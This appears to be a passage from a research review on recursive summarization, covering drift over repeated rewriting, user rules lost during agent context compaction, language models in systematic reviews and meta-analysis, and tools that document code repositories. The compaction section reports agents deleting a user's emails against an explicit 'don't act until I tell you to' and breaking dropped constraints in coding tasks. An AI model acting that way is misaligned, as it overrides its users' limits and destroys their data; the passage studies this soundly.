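*From 'May' to 'Is'* also had models rewrite the same text repeatedly. Most of the shift in certainty came in the first rewrite for scientific text, but for medical text it kept growing with each rewrite. The medical pattern is worse for a system overview, because each additional level of merging would make a doubtful finding sound more certain.

### Drift over repeated rewriting

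Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of drift in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a model a text written by a person, then passed each output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instructions, for 50 rewrites in all. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions, which were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

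They wanted to know whether different texts would converge on the same "attractor", a state toward which repeated rewriting pulls them. To find out, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

where I and s are constants estimated from the chains. If s is close to 0, the final text hardly depends on the starting text and the attractor is strong. Suppose that difficulty is measured in years of schooling, I is 6 and s is 0.5. A text that starts at 8 ends at 10, and one that starts at 20 ends at 16. A text that starts at 12 stays there, so 12 is the attractor.

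Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than constrained ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. Texts at the end of a chain often differed significantly from those after one step, so testing a model on a single rewrite can miss a bias that becomes large later. Perez and colleagues did not measure certainty or check facts, but if certainty behaves like the properties they measured, a tentative finding and a firm one could end up sounding equally certain after enough rewrites.

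Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each version's claims against the original. Translating through French, German or Dutch caused little loss of factual accuracy, and Thai caused the most. When each round used four languages and two models, the original supported only about 5 percent of the claims by the tenth round.

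In one chain through Thai, the original article reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the second round, the slabs had become one slab and the car was worth "up to" £50,000. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the fiftieth it was receiving $50,000 in compensation. The number stayed the same while it changed from the car's value to a fine and then to compensation, so checking that the figures in an overview also appear in the sources would not catch these errors.

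Two changes reduced the distortion. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or modify details preserved more facts. With a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. With almost no randomness, repeated translation can reach a text that translates back into itself and so stops changing. A low temperature is less likely to help with summarization, because each step has to shorten the text. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones would probably distort the texts more slowly.

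### Rules lost in compaction

Compaction is a better test of repeated summarization than these chains. Current agents depend on it, each summary must be much shorter than the history it replaces, and researchers can check whether a particular instruction is still in the summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

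When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as drop the restriction. In one session, the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

Two other papers measured how many rules survive compaction. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) compressed 20 agents' configuration files, which contain standing instructions such as safety rules. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) ran three models on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, and also examined 44 real coding sessions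 between people and agents. The table gives the share of rules that survived the first compaction.

| Rules tracked | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Instructions that Wang and colleagues planted in histories of about 100,000 tokens | 17% |
| Safety rules in configuration files | 53% |
| ProgramBench's three rules | about 69% |
| 269 constraints from users in real coding sessions | 81% |

The first figure is low partly because of the test's design. Wang and colleagues built many of their histories by joining unrelated conversations, so a planted instruction often had nothing to do with the text around it. They also relied mostly on small open-weight models. But no method kept more than 28.6 percent of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects. On one set of histories, retention was about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew, while the summaries stayed about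 the same length.

Zerhoudi and colleagues then repeated the compression, halving the length each time. Recall, the share of safety rules that survived, fell from 53 percent after one round to 10 percent after five. If every round had independently kept 53 percent, only 4 percent would have been left. Rules that survived the first round were therefore more likely to survive later ones, with about a two-in-three chance per round. Five halvings leave about 3 percent of the original text, so much of the loss comes from the shorter length. Cutting the files to 10 percent of their length in a single step kept 24 percent of the rules.

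These figures may be too high, because the automatic test checked only for a rule's key words. Two people reviewed a sample of results from several compression methods and judged that 28 percent of the rules scored as preserved were weaker than the originals. In most of those cases, the key words remained but a qualifier was missing. For example, "Never restart the pump without a second operator present" could be reduced to a rule about restarting the pump with an operator and still pass such a test.

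On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The prompt had explicitly asked the models to include constraints that should persist. Across all three models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. Part of this increase is probably because Opus compacted much less often than the other two and so contributed few of the later summaries.

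### Why some instructions survive better than others

Salle and colleagues sorted the constraints from the real coding sessions by type. Summaries lost 6.2 percent of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They lost 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch this file". A second judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5 percent instead of 19 percent, but also found far higher losses for the last two types.

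The researchers' explanation is that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, such as a description of what it is building. It can continue without a record of what it must leave alone, although it may then do so incorrectly. An agent can also recover many feature requirements by reading the files it has already written, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

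This is also why they call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal is fixed and the work is saved in files, so an agent can lose its rules and still score well. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when compaction happened more often. Similarly, a system overview could lose most of its qualifiers and still pass a test of what each component does. The explanation fits the pattern of losses, but nobody has tested it directly. One way would be to save the prohibitions in a file and check whether summaries then drop them more often.

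How much harm the lost rules cause is less certain. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3 percent of cases where the summary had kept it. In the coding sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction. The inbox experiment found a much larger effect, but in that experiment the user's next message pushed the agent toward the forbidden action.

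### Keeping rules out of the summarizer's hands

A simple remedy is to store the user's constraints separately and never summarize them. Wang and colleagues used a model to extract the constraints into a list and added the list to each compacted history. This kept more than 90 percent of the constraints in all three test settings. Merely telling the summarizer to look for constraints was much less effective and kept under 40 percent in the hardest setting.

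Zerhoudi and colleagues built a more elaborate version called TypeCompact. A model first classifies each line as a constraint, procedure, belief (a statement of fact), preference or past event. TypeCompact copies constraints and procedures word for word and compresses or drops the rest. A program then checks that every constraint is still there, and if they don't all fit, it reports the result as unsafe instead of silently dropping some. After five rounds, recall of safety rules was 96 percent.

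That figure counts only the rules that the classifier had recognized, and recognition is the difficult part. GPT-5.4-mini always identified a rule as a constraint when it was phrased as a command, but only 62 percent of the time when it was phrased as a statement, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised the latter rate to 90 percent.

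On 200 medical scenarios, TypeCompact preserved the critical warning in 95.5 percent of cases, and an ordinary summary by Sonnet 4.6 preserved it in 81 percent. But keeping only the beginning of the document preserved it in 93.5 percent, so this test is weak evidence that the sorting helps.

Component explanations consist mostly of statements of fact, which TypeCompact would usually treat as beliefs and compress. At 50 percent compression, it preserved only half of the beliefs, fewer than the simpler methods did. For example, "The backup pump starts by itself, provided the control unit has power" would escape compression only if the classifier recognized that losing the condition could cause harm. A 1,000-token overview also has room for only about 50 such sentences. A builder could keep the full list of critical conditions in a separate file and link to it from the overview.

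### Checking each entry against its source

Summaries can also introduce new instructions. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from the open-source agent OpenClaw on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and computer apps. They checked whether each entry had a basis in the apps' outputs or the previous summary. Up to 68 percent of the entries listing remaining tasks had no such basis, compared with about 3 percent of those recording exact identifiers such as names and numbers.

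They then traced 35 failed runs to their causes. In 29 of them, the agent had followed a specific entry in the summary, and only four of those entries had support. The most common problem, in 15 runs, was a rewritten constraint. For example, a user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the task as sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for.

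Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, deletes unsupported entries before the agent reads the summary. For each entry, a program finds relevant passages in the apps' outputs. A separate model then estimates the probability that the entry contains information from those passages or from the previous summary, and the program deletes the entry if that probability is below 0.5. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts. OfficeBench is a second benchmark, with tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

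| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary compaction | With source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

On both benchmarks, the check recovered more than half of the performance GPT-5.6 Luna had lost through compaction, and it cost less than $0.002 per task. Average success over the three attempts rose less, by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three of the settings, and fell by a point in the fourth.

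The method worked partly because the user's original request stayed in the agent's context, so the agent could go back to the words "as per their request" once the distorted version was gone. A model at the top of a merge tree doesn't have the original text. The judge also checks only whether an entry has a source, not whether it is correct, and supported entries were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2 versus 90.6 percent). In one task the judge deleted a useful note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients, and MiniMax-M3 then failed two of its three attempts.

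The check's main weakness in handling lost qualifiers is that it can only delete entries. The program would keep "The backup pump starts by itself when pressure drops" because it has a clear source, and would not restore the missing condition. To find such losses, the judge would have to search the source passage for conditions, limits and doubts that the entry leaves out.

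## Trials in systematic reviews and meta-analysis

Evidence synthesis, the combining of many studies into one answer, is much older than language models, and medicine has a formal procedure for it. A systematic review tries to find every study that bears on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and to work out what the studies show together. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, note that this often takes more than a year. The team writes a protocol in advance and then works through six steps:

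1. Search databases for studies that might be relevant.
2. Screen the results against fixed criteria, first by title and abstract and then by full text.
3. Extract the data from each eligible study, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect.
4. Judge each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its methods distorted its result.
5. Pool the results statistically. This step is the meta-analysis.
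6. Rate how certain the combined answer is.

Researchers have tested language models on systematic reviews and meta-analyses more thoroughly than on any other task that turns many reports into one answer, largely because expert results already exist for comparison. Cochrane is an international network that produces systematic reviews, and its *Data and tools* page offers downloads of individual study results, pooled estimates and bias judgments. Anyone can give a model the same studies and compare its output with the experts' at each step. Most collections of component explanations have no such reference answers. A review is also easier than a system overview in that the team settles the question before reading the studies.

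### How pooling works

Suppose three trials test whether a drug prevents strokes. Each reports a log risk ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. Zero means no effect, and a negative number means fewer strokes among treated patients. Dividing this estimate by its standard error, which measures its uncertainty, gives z. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

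| Trial | Log risk ratio | Standard error | z | Weight (1 ÷ standard error²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.20 | −1.50 | 25.0 |
| B | −0.25 | 0.18 | −1.39 | 30.9 |
| C | −0.35 | 0.22 | −1.59 | 20.7 |

No trial is significant alone. To pool them, a reviewer weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so that more precise trials count for more:

pooled estimate = (25.0 × −0.30 + 30.9 × −0.25 + 20.7 × −0.35) ÷ 76.5 = −0.293

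standard error = 1 ÷ √76.5 = 0.114

z = −0.293 ÷ 0.114 = −2.57

The pooled result is significant and corresponds to about 25 percent fewer strokes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 40 percent. The formula assumes that all three trials estimate the same effect. Reviewers often use a version that allows for real differences between trials, but these three agree so closely that both versions give the same answer.

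Suppose a model summarizes each trial in a sentence and then merges the sentences. "The trial found no significant effect on strokes" is a faithful summary of each trial, and "Three trials found no significant effect" is a faithful summary of those sentences. A reader would conclude that the drug probably doesn't work, even though the trials together are good evidence that it does.

A better summarizer at the top of the tree could not fix this, because the same three sentences could describe trials with a different pooled result. If the three estimates had been −0.30, +0.25 and +0.05, with the same standard errors, each trial would again have found no significant effect, but the pooled estimate would be 0.016, almost zero. Passing up each estimate with its standard error would distinguish the two cases, because those two numbers form a mergeable summary in the sense explained earlier.

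### Early tests of free-text merging

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, 2023) tested whether models that write summaries directly from several studies reflect the balance of the evidence. They used about 2,600 Cochrane reviews covering 16,500 trials. With an older program, RobotReviewer, they predicted whether each summary reported a significant effect, then compared that prediction with the actual meta-analysis.

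GPT-4's summaries matched the meta-analysis 64.0 percent of the time, and the human authors' summaries did so 68.6 percent of the time. Neither figure is impressive, because only about a third of the reviews found a significant effect, so always answering "no effect" would have been right about as often. A fairer score averages F1 over the two possible answers. GPT-4 scored 0.628 on this measure, the human summaries scored 0.577, and always answering "no effect" would score about 0.4.

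DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 scored well because it opened with direct statements about whether the treatment worked, which RobotReviewer could easily classify. GPT-4 probably did not understand the evidence better than the human reviewers, who hedge more. One review, for example, concluded that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom" in children with migraine, and RobotReviewer classified this as no significant difference, although the meta-analysis had found one.

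Two further tests depend less on comparisons with human writers. In the first, the researchers shuffled the order of the studies, which shouldn't affect the conclusion. Most of the models sometimes reversed their conclusions, though GPT-4 did so less than most. In the second, the researchers removed studies from 139 reviews with conflicting evidence so that each meta-analysis's result changed from significant to not significant, or the reverse. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 53.0 percent and its F1 to 0.511. Its summaries often didn't reflect the changed evidence, perhaps because it had memorized the original conclusions.

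As a remedy, DeYoung and colleagues had a model write several candidate summaries, kept one whose conclusion matched that of most of the individual trials, and let the system decline to answer if none did. This raised the F1 of most models, though one declined in 43 percent of cases. But in the stroke example, most of the trials found no significant effect, so this method would select a summary with the wrong conclusion.

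A second early experiment came closer to recursive summarization. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-3 summarize 100 articles, each about a single trial. Medically trained readers rated most of the summaries coherent and found that they captured the key results. Omissions were more common than errors.

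The researchers then had GPT-3 summarize the abstract of each study included in 50 Cochrane reviews and write an overall conclusion for each review from those summaries. Readers judged that the summaries supported most of the conclusions, but more than half of the conclusions disagreed with what the Cochrane experts had written. GPT-3 usually reported that the treatment was beneficial, while the experts were more cautious. In over 70 percent of GPT-3's outputs, at least a quarter of the sentences were close copies of sentences in the input.

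Part of the disagreement may be unavoidable, because the experts had the full studies and the pooled statistics while GPT-3 had only summaries of abstracts. Any model at the top of a merge tree also works only from summaries. The result shows that faithfulness to the input is not enough when the summaries conflict, because some of them can support a conclusion that misrepresents the whole set.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models may weigh conflicting studies much better. Most recent research has moved from asking for a conclusion in one go to testing whether a model can do the separate steps of a review.

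### Finding and screening studies

Search tools based on language models still seem to miss too many relevant studies for systematic reviews. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, an online collection of findings on these tools, reports that Elicit, a commercial research assistant, found fewer of the relevant studies than the searches behind completed reviews did, although a larger share of its results was relevant. Its results also changed when users repeated a search. Missing studies are a more serious problem than irrelevant results, which reviewers can see and discard.

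In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 422 meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals. AI agents get each review's question and criteria, along with a collection that mixes the eligible studies with similar but ineligible ones. Xie and colleagues evaluated the agents stage by stage and concluded that existing systems still fall short.

Language models have done much better at screening. The best-known evidence comes from otto-SR, which a team led by Christian Cao developed at the University of Toronto. According to the UBC Wiki, it uses two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews and 4,495 data items from seven. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and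 specificity is the share of ineligible ones that it rejects.

| Task and measure | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction, accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 50 are eligible. At these screening rates, otto-SR would miss about 2 of the 50 and the researchers about 9. Otto-SR would wrongly keep about 209 ineligible records and the researchers about 189. Roughly four out of five records that either of them kept would be ineligible. Somebody would have to remove these later, which is tedious but doesn't distort the review's answer as nine missing studies might.

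The comparison has two weaknesses. It scored screeners against the original reviewers' decisions, so a screener that correctly kept a study the reviewers had overlooked would lose points. The reviews had also already been published, so their lists of included studies may have been in the models' training data.

A later test in the same project avoids much of this. Otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, working through 146,276 citations. Two people reviewed every discrepancy between its results and the originals. It wrongly excluded no studies in about three quarters of the reviews. It also found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Memorized lists can't explain the extra studies, though some may have appeared after the original searches. When the researchers pooled the checked data, two reviews gained a statistically significant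 result and one lost statistical significance.

Three changes out of 12 is a lot, which suggests that incomplete evidence is a real problem in reviews by people. But a small change in the estimate can be enough for a result to gain or lose significance. In the stroke example, leaving out trial C moves z from −2.57 to −2.04, and the result would then have been insignificant if trial B had been slightly less precise.

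### Extracting the data

Human accuracy is a low standard for data extraction. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research that found errors in around 15 percent of the data items in systematic reviews, most of them minor, such as rounding mistakes. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026) cites a range of 15 to over 40 percent for one person working alone. Having two people extract the same data reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The researchers in the otto-SR test had a 20 percent error rate, which is consistent with these figures.

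Errors in extraction matter differently from errors in prose because the pooling formula uses every number as recorded. Suppose someone swaps the treated and control groups in trial B and records +0.25 instead of −0.25. The pooled estimate falls from −0.293 to −0.092, z becomes −0.80, and the drug appears not to work. If someone instead records trial C's standard error as 0.022 instead of 0.22, that trial gets 97 percent of the total weight and z becomes −16. A program could flag the second error because the number is implausible, but the first error looks like an ordinary result.

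If errors are independent, the chance that all six numbers from the three trials are right is 65 percent at otto-SR's accuracy and 26 percent at the human researchers'. Most errors are small, so these odds are less serious than they sound. Hamilton and colleagues (2025) repeated the searches, full-text screening and data extraction of published reviews and found inconsistencies that rarely changed the pooled estimates meaningfully. A count of the errors that change an answer is therefore more informative than an error rate.

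Otto-SR's 93.1 percent is also higher than the typical figure. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a single model is about 80 percent accurate overall, with 82 percent for clinical studies and 72 percent for social science. Models extracted simple items, such as the study's location or the type of treatment, with 80 to 90 percent accuracy, but did markedly worse on outcomes and study design, which matter more for pooling results.

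One way to reduce the errors is to have two models extract the same item and accept the answer only if they agree. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were 94 percent accurate on the items they agreed on, and the hallucination rate fell from about 2.5 to 0.25 percent. People would still have to settle the items on which the models disagree, which would be at least about 15 percent of the total if each model is right 80 percent of the time and 94 percent of the shared answers are right.

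Headline accuracy figures need careful reading. A randomized trial of an extraction tool built on OpenAI's o3 reported perfect accuracy. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, point out that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, including place, theme and a short summary. Every field could be completed from the abstract, and none recorded an effect size. The result shows that a model can sort articles by topic, which few people doubted. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) reports that most evaluations have used one model, a small dataset or a single run, and that several relied on language models to assess their own output.

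The answer keys have problems too. In *Core open science practices*, two trained people labeled articles independently and an expert settled their disagreements. An audit of the labels for data sharing still corrected about a third of those it examined. Most of the corrections came from different definitions of sharing, so a model could lose points for using a reasonable definition other than the annotators' own.

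### Bias, certainty and the choice of question

Judging a study's risk of bias is partly subjective, but Otto-SR's ratings agreed closely with the answer key. On Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.98 for randomized trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. AC2 gives partial credit for near misses and tends to be higher than Cohen's kappa when most studies receive the same rating, so an AC2 of 0.98 is less impressive than a kappa of 0.98 would be.

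The AI Search Evidence Wiki concludes, more pessimistically, that general-purpose models used alone have not agreed with experts closely enough to make these judgments without supervision. Combining human and model ratings may help with simple checklists, but the benefit falls sharply when the task requires understanding context. The two findings are compatible if otto-SR's purpose-built workflow does better than a chatbot given a plain request, or if its 12 reviews contained many easy cases. otto-SR's lower score on diagnostic studies also fits the view that some kinds of appraisal are harder.

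The remaining judgments have had less testing. They include choosing a question worth answering, deciding whether the studies are similar enough to pool, and explaining how far the answer applies. Rupa Sarkar, Cochrane's editor in chief since March 2026, argues in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that these tasks need human specialists. Models may also distort certainty ratings by dropping expressions of doubt and widening the scope of conclusions, as they do when summarizing single studies.

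### What extraction followed by computation gains

These results support dividing the work so that a model reads each study and fills in a form, people check the doubtful entries, and an ordinary program pools the data. This removes both faults that DeYoung and colleagues found in free-text merging, because a weighted average is the same regardless of the order of the studies and changes by exactly the right amount when one is added or removed.

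Mistakes are also easier to find and fix. A reviewer can compare one number in a table with one passage in a study, and an empty cell is easier to notice than an omission from prose. If a number is wrong, the program can recalculate the answer immediately after it is corrected. With free-text merging, the model would have to rewrite every summary that depends on the error, and the new versions might differ in other ways.

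Sarkar also proposes separating data extraction from individual reviews. At present, a group reviewing malaria treatments for children and a group reviewing treatments for adults each screen and extract data from the same kinds of studies separately. A shared database, built by AI and verified by people, would let both groups skip that work. A large organization could likewise extract structured data from its component explanations once and use it for many overviews.

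How much of this method applies to other summaries depends on the material. A model could read each of the Pentagon's audit notices and record the type of deficiency, the amount of money involved and whether the problem remains open, and a program could then total the results. But one formula could combine the stroke trials because they all measured the same thing. Component explanations describe different parts, and findings such as "the pump needs power" and "the valve sticks" can't be averaged.

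A form can still help with material like this, even without any arithmetic. If it has a required field for the conditions under which a component works, the extracting model has to record a condition such as "provided the control unit has power" or leave a visible gap. Like the court-case checklists described earlier, though, a form captures only what its designer thought to ask about.

### Testing the tools in working reviews

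Most of the evidence so far comes from reviews that people had already finished. In a live review, the team has to learn the software, check its output and deal with its errors. Sarkar reports that, in Cochrane's experience, the whole process takes longer with current tools than by hand. By contrast, Cao estimates in a May 2026 conference abstract that otto-SR did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. Cao's estimate seems to compare the tool's running time with the labor of traditional reviews, while Sarkar includes the time it takes to train the tool and its users.

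The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods (CESAR) compares people working alone, people working with AI tools, and the tools working without help on 10 to 15 updates of real Cochrane reviews. It covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Its design is based on the adaptive platform trials of the COVID-19 pandemic, which tested several treatments against one shared control group and dropped the ones that failed. CESAR can likewise remove a weak tool partway through and add a new one without starting over, which is sensible because a model can be out of date before a conventional study is finished.

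Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 tools submitted by developers. According to Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the study will drop a tool if its result on any accuracy measure falls below a minimum, or if the upper end of that result's 95 percent confidence interval falls below a higher target.

| Measure | Minimum result | Target for the upper end of the interval |
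|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Full-text screening specificity | 50% | 60% |
| Data extraction sensitivity | 90% | 98% |

The screening and extraction sensitivity limits come from a survey of what people in the field expect of AI, because no agreed standard exists. The limits are demanding enough that the human researchers in the otto-SR test, whose sensitivity was 81.7 percent, would barely have met the minimum and would probably have missed the target. The study will also drop a tool if more than 3 percent of its extractions contain major errors, meaning errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion if left uncorrected. CESAR classes less serious errors as moderate or inconsequential, so a rounding mistake counts less than a swapped treatment group.

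The researchers will run each automated task ten times in one day to show how much the output varies. They will also trace how errors affect the pooled estimates and the certainty ratings. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner describes this as the first attempt to quantify the effect of AI errors on a review's findings and conclusions. That effect is also the most important thing to measure in system overviews, because readers care more about whether the overall picture is wrong than about how many entries are.

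The sample may be too small to settle the question. If errors changed the conclusion of one review in ten, a study of 15 reviews would have about a one-in-five chance of finding no changed conclusions. RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, invested in one of the two tools, Nested Knowledge, in 2024. Gartlehner disclosed this and reports no personal ties to either tool. In September 2026, Cochrane (2026) expected the first findings later that year.

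### Guidance on responsible use

Until such results are available, review teams have to decide for themselves whether a tool is good enough. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89 percent of respondents had used some form of automation, most often for screening. Respondents often abandoned these tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence SynthEsis), whose fourth version came out in March 2026. It includes tables on the current state of AI for each stage of a review and a "responsible handover" framework for judging whether a tool is ready for use. Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools* presents the handover framework as a way to weigh a tool's performance and the responsibilities of the people who use it. Cochrane also used the handover framework to choose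 the tools for CESAR, giving double weight to agreement with RAISE and to the quality of the developers' own testing.

Cochrane and three other organizations that set standards for evidence synthesis have adopted a joint position based on the same principles. In it, Flemyng and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could make reviews faster and cheaper but warn that misuse could worsen existing biases and make reviews less reliable. Review authors remain responsible for their reviews, whatever tools they use. Cochrane reviews now have a separate heading for authors to disclose their use of AI.

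Published studies of the tools often fall short of this standard. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found that reports on language models used for review tasks usually described good performance but rarely included safeguards that a reader could verify.

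## Tests on software documentation

Software is a good test of system overviews because researchers can compare the overview with the system itself. A project's code is usually in one collection of files, called a repository, and a program can read it and compute which parts depend on which. If a description makes a claim about what a function does, someone can run the function to check. Many projects also have documentation written by their developers, which researchers can compare with the model's overview. Unlike with the Pentagon notices, the component explanations often don't exist yet, so the model has to write them before it can merge them.

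### How CodeWiki builds an overview

Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeWiki*, describe a system that documents a whole repository in four steps:

1. A parser lists the functions and classes in the code and the links between them, such as one function calling another. This produces a dependency graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A depends on B.
2. The system finds the entry points, which are parts that nothing else depends on, such as the command that starts the program. It then divides the repository into a tree of modules, working from the components' identifiers because the full code would be too long.
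3. An agent documents each module at the bottom of the tree. It has the module's full code and can follow dependencies into other modules. If a module is too complex, the agent splits it and passes the parts to other agents, up to three levels deep.
4. A model writes the documentation for each parent module from its children's documentation, the module tree and the dependency information. This repeats until one overview covers the repository.

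The fourth step usefully adds dependency information to hierarchical merging. This information comes from a program, so a poor summary at a lower level can't erase a connection between two components. But CodeWiki reduces every kind of link to "depends on". A graph like this could record that the backup pump depends on its control unit, but not that the pump fails to start if the unit loses power.

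### What CodeWiki's scores measure

Hoang and colleagues tested CodeWiki on seven open-source projects. Three models turned the projects' official documentation into checklists of 46 to 96 requirements, and three model judges marked whether the generated documentation met each one. The score is a weighted average out of 100. CodeWiki used Claude Sonnet 4, and its main competitor was DeepWiki, a commercial product.

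| Project and main language | Lines of code | CodeWiki | DeepWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer, TypeScript | 136,000 | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| OpenHands, Python | 230,000 | 82.5 | 73.0 |
| ML-Agents, C# | 86,000 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Svelte, JavaScript | 125,000 | 72.0 | 68.5 |
| Wazuh, C | 1,447,000 | 64.2 | 68.7 |
| Logstash, Java | 117,000 | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Electron, C++ | 184,000 | 42.3 | 44.1 |
| Average | – | 68.8 | 64.1 |

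CodeWiki scored lower than DeepWiki on the C and C++ projects, and its documentation of Electron met only 48 of 92 requirements. Hoang and colleagues blame features of C and C++ that are hard to analyze, such as manual memory management. They may be right, but the test used only one project per language, so it can't separate the effect of the language from that of the project, and the Java project scored lower than the C one. Size doesn't explain the results either, since the largest project didn't have the lowest score.

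These scores measure coverage of the official documentation and are weak evidence of faithfulness. A score doesn't change if the generated documentation includes a false statement about something that isn't on the checklist, or a true and important fact that the developers never wrote down. The models may also have been trained on earlier versions of these projects. The researchers used versions of the code from after the models' training, but several projects had been public for years before that. In a small check on human preferences, three people chose CodeWiki in seven of nine comparisons, all on projects where it had the higher score.

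### Grouping code by feature

A tree that follows a project's folders works badly if the folders are badly organized. In iTrust, a healthcare program, one folder holds 45 of the 137 files, and an earlier tool's summary of that folder was little more than a list of everything the program does. *RepoSummary* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups code by what it does. It summarizes each method (a unit of code that performs one operation), then clusters the methods by the similarity of their summaries and the computed links between them. A model describes each cluster as a feature, such as "retrieve all my messages", and the system keeps source links from the feature to its methods. RAPTOR also clusters text by meaning, but without computed links.

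Zhu and colleagues tested RepoSummary against earlier tools on three Java projects whose developers had listed the features and the files that implement them. With GPT-4o mini, RepoSummary completely covered 71.1 percent of the listed features, compared with 61.2 percent for HGEN, the best earlier tool. RepoSummary's coverage fell to 61.1 percent when the clustering ignored the computed links, so the links seem to account for much of its advantage. With Claude 3, however, its lead over HGEN was one percentage point, 62.6 to 61.6 percent.

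The source links were less reliable than the descriptions. RepoSummary found 53.0 percent of the developer-recorded links between features and files, compared with 29.9 percent for HGEN, but only about a quarter of the links it produced were correct. The links still help someone looking for a place to start. For one iTrust feature, a tool that followed the folder structure gave 69 links, two of them correct, while RepoSummary gave four, three of them correct. However, a safety reviewer who relied on the links to find all the relevant code would miss nearly half of it.

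The two main judges, GPT-5 and Claude 4, often disagreed about whether a feature was completely covered. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.32 for RepoSummary and 0.07 for the folder-based tool, and the second figure is hardly better than chance. A third model settled the disagreements. On the two projects that people also scored, the final averages were close to the human averages (78.3 and 76.5 percent for RepoSummary), so the totals are more reliable than the individual verdicts.

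### Architecture descriptions

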